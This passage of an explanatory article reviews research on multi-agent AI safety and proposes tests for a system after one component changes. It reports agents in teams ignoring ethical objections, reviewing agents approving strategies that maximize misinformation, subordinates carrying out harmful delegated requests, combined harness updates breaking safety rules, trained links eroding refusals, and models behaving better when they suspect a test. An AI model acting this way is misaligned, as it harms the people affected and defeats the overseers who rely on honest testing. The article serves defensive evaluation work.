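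The formula would make sense for a list of articles for fact-checkers to examine first, so the programming agent may have misunderstood what the priority was for. If so, the error resembles the reversed ticket scale, except that here the business figure improves.

Agents also ignored objections or failed to raise them. In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns received no reply, and the others stopped emailing them. Some agents added caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, one programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another for approval. The second had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. Agents that share a model are also weaker reviewers of one another.

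These explanations come from reading transcripts. The researchers did not remove one cause at a time to measure how much each contributed. They did vary the consultancy's structure, sampling 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure.

### The upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5, and fitted a regression to the scores:

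score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × new + β₃ × team × new

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₁ is the gap between a team and a single agent with the old model. The upgrade changes a single agent's score by β₂ and a team's score by β₂ + β₃, so the gap with the new model is β₁ + β₃. The table gives the ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

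| Task | Old gap (β₁) | Change for a single agent (β₂) | Extra change for a team (β₃) | Total change for a team (β₂ + β₃) | New gap (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | +0.504 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis care | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | +0.171 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | +0.213 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed. In the news task, the new model made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

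For anyone replacing a component, the comparison between β₂ and β₂ + β₃ matters most, because a test of the model alone measures only β₂. In the consultancy, that test would have shown the ethics score improving by 0.066, too small to distinguish from chance, while the team's score rose by 0.504. Business scores fell by 0.087 for a single agent and by 0.575 for a team. The team became more ethical in this case, but testing the model alone could just as easily have missed a change for the worse.

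Teams can still produce bad results when the average gap is close to zero. With Opus 4.5, they occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two of the consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about influencing voters. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap has stayed small.

### Mixed results with other models

Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. GPT-5-Mini did worse in a team because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so it was too unreliable for a fair comparison.

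OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against six criteria from OpenAI's Model Spec. They found differences in only some tasks, including one of 1.4 points in the bank example. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained these models to follow the Model Spec, and many of its principles are instructions that the experiment did not include.

Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic situations a single agent follows its specification but a team of agents running the same model does not. They chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results do not show how often ordinary teams misbehave. They also studied only two kinds of work, and note that with other applications or harnesses, a team might be more aligned than a single agent.

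Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Delegated Misalignment*. They tested six models on 49 harmful requests, first as a single agent and then as a pair of agents running on the same model. In the pair, a principal received the request and could delegate work to a subordinate, which saw only the principal's instruction.

| Model | Carried out in full by a single agent | Carried out in full by the subordinate |
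|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

Claude became safer in a pair because the principal refused more often and seldom passed on a harmful instruction. The larger increases need some caution, partly because the principal's prompt included pressure such as a deadline, which could itself have made the pair more compliant. The right-hand column also counts any instruction that the subordinate carried out in full, even if the principal tried to remove the harmful part first. GPT-5's principal passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of cases, so some of the 36.7% may have been harmless work.

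The neighbouring model mattered too. As a subordinate to a more permissive principal, GPT-5 carried out 61.2% of the tasks. A safeguard called accountability tracing reduced the share of harmful instructions that DeepSeek's principal passed on from 65.3% to 6.1%, but increased the share that GPT-5's subordinate carried out from 36.7% to 53.1%. A company that changed models and kept the old safeguard could therefore make its system less safe.

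### Updates that are safe separately

Some agents update parts of their own harness as they gain experience, for example by saving a memory or rewriting a prompt. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two such updates can be safe separately but unsafe together. The paper studies single agents, but the same problem could arise in a chain, where different teams may maintain an agent's prompt, memory and tools.

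In one of their examples, everyone in an authorized group may use the accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but together they do, even though nobody decided that he should have it.

For each request, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a compositional failure only if the agent was safe in the first three runs, could still do its task with either update alone, and broke a safety rule with both. They also checked the agent's tool calls and other actions for evidence that the combination had caused the violation. No attacker was involved, and the agent ran on Qwen3-32B throughout.

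The table shows how many failures they found on three safety benchmarks and how many remained with each of three protections.

| Benchmark | Cases in which both updates passed alone | Unsafe together | Remaining after retesting the whole harness | Remaining when checking every action | Remaining when checking selected combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
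| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The 43 failures show that the problem can arise without an attack, but the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in real systems. For example, all the AgentDojo cases use variations of one banking task and the same tool update.

Zhang and colleagues also found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined. The agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair, so even a team that tested all pairs would have approved all three updates.

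Retesting the whole harness after each update still missed 12 of the 43 failures. A test run reveals a dangerous combination only if it happens to activate both updates, and the first run that does so may come weeks after the release. The researchers therefore built a monitor that works while the agent is running. It keeps a list of combinations whose members might interact. When a component changes, the monitor adds combinations related to that change, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. If every member of a listed combination becomes active in the same step, the monitor checks the agent's action before it takes effect.

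This monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds. But both protections relied on the benchmark's own criterion for safety, which a company would not have for its own system. A company would need a reliable way to decide whether an action is safe, as well as a way to decide when to check.

### A trained link between unchanged agents

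In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) tested whether trained interfaces like those in LatBridge, which they call links, affect how a system responds to harmful requests. They trained the links on 1,904 harmless mathematics examples and left the models unchanged. The table gives the average score for compliance with harmful requests on four benchmarks, from 0 (safest) to 100 (worst).

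| Arrangement | Communication by text | Communication through trained links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three agents in a row | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 |

The links made the systems faster and improved accuracy in five of six comparisons on mathematics and science questions. In the two-agent system, accuracy in mathematics rose from 51.5% to 65.3%. A team that tested only speed and accuracy would have approved the change.

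The links seem to make the receiving model less likely to start with a refusal. In the two-agent system, the probability that it did so fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link. The model could still refuse, since the compliance score dropped from 31.1 to 1.6 when the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sorry". Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on harmless questions rewarded the link for producing answers but not for preserving refusals.

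They also showed that an attacker who controls the training of the links can make the effect much larger. To try to repair the damaged systems, they retrained only the links, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to mathematics questions. Across nine damaged systems, the average compliance score fell from 70.3 to 4.8, lower than before the attacks. Accuracy returned to its original level in mathematics but remained about three points lower on science questions. The tests do not show whether the repaired systems also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. All the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

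### Testing a changed component

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing the assembled system instead of relying on tests of its components. It suggests starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then gradually making the environment more realistic. The experiments above suggest four tests for a single changed component.

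Suppose the company with the ticket queue wants to replace the model behind its triage agent. The company has a general rule that any ticket mentioning a danger to someone's health must reach a person, even if the technical fault is trivial.

1. **Test the new component alone.** The company runs the new triage agent on its test tickets and checks that the model still follows its developer's specification. This is quick, and any fault it finds clearly belongs to the new component.
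2. **Test the whole system before and after the change.** Both versions receive the same tickets several times, and the company records what finally happens to each one. It should score the business goal and the constraints separately, because the news program gained views while its misinformation increased. This has to happen while the old model is still available.
3. **Vary the neighbours.** The company repeats the test with other versions of the router that it may soon use, and with one that accepts almost any instruction.
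4. **Check that the constraints reach every sub-task.** The company looks for the health rule in what each agent receives, and then checks that the rule affects what the agent does.

The third test matters because results from one arrangement may not apply to another. *Emergence World* (2026), which introduces a platform for long-running groups of agents, warns that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other vendors, and recommends testing in representative mixtures. The order of agents can also matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), rearranging the same agents changed the share of cases that a system approved by up to 59 percentage points. That result came from a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

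The fourth test can begin with the format of the handoff. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that passes a booking to a second agent. When the request was in ordinary text, the second agent guessed the missing details and booked a business-class flight from the wrong airport. When the request was a form with separate fields for the airport and the class, the agent noticed the gaps and asked about them. A handoff could also have a required field for constraints, and an empty field would show that a manager had left them out.

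But an agent can receive a constraint and ignore it. A stronger test is to change the constraint and see whether the result changes. For the news program, the team could run the task once with a limit of 5% misinformation and once with no limit. If the program recommends the same number of false articles both times, the limit is probably not affecting the ranking code.

The company should test objections in the same way. It can give a reviewing agent a change that plainly breaks the health rule and see whether the agent rejects it. It can also have one agent raise a justified objection and check whether the final output reflects it. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests for human overseers, with deliberate errors among the actions submitted for their approval.

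### Cost and the number of combinations

Testing a whole system takes many runs. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times, for a total of 250 runs for one model in one arrangement. Comparing two models, each as a single agent and as a team, takes 1,000 runs. Bhardwaj assumes that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, so this comparison would cost $5,000 to $15,000. A company might pay that for a model upgrade but not for every prompt edit. For small edits, it could run only the tasks whose constraints the edit might affect.

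The number of combinations grows faster than the number of components. If each of four agents has three possible versions, there are 81 possible systems. Nine well-chosen systems cover every pair of versions, and 27 cover every set of three. Testing nine would be a reasonable compromise, but it could miss failures like the 18 that needed three updates. If only one agent changes, the company needs to test just one new system, which is a good reason to change one component at a time.

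A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents cannot test every combination, because it does not know which agents its own will encounter. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) proposes testing each new agent against a fixed seed set, such as the agents already in use. With 20 agents, testing every pair would take 190 tests, while testing each against a seed set of three would take 60. If the test is designed correctly, all the agents that pass are compatible with one another. But working well with the seed set is not enough to ensure this, and some suitable agents will fail any correct test that uses only the seed set.

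Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to one another and to their surroundings, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Existing tests deal with this by simplifying the system, which leaves a wide gap between what they measure and what happens in real use.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test than in real use. The bank's request to Shen's consultancy comes close to stating that the plan is illegal, so a model might well suspect a test.

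Recognizing the test could affect the comparison between single agents and teams. A single agent sees the whole request, while an agent in a team may see only a request for financial projections, which contains fewer clues that it is part of a test. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, part of the ethics gap may reflect how easily each agent could recognize it. Better recognition could also explain part of the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. Shen and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

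A shadow run is harder for the model to recognize as a test because the requests are real. This works well for the ticket queue, which has plenty of tickets. It works less well for rare and serious violations, because real requests may contain few situations in which an agent could cause serious harm. If the company invents more of them, the model may again recognize the test.
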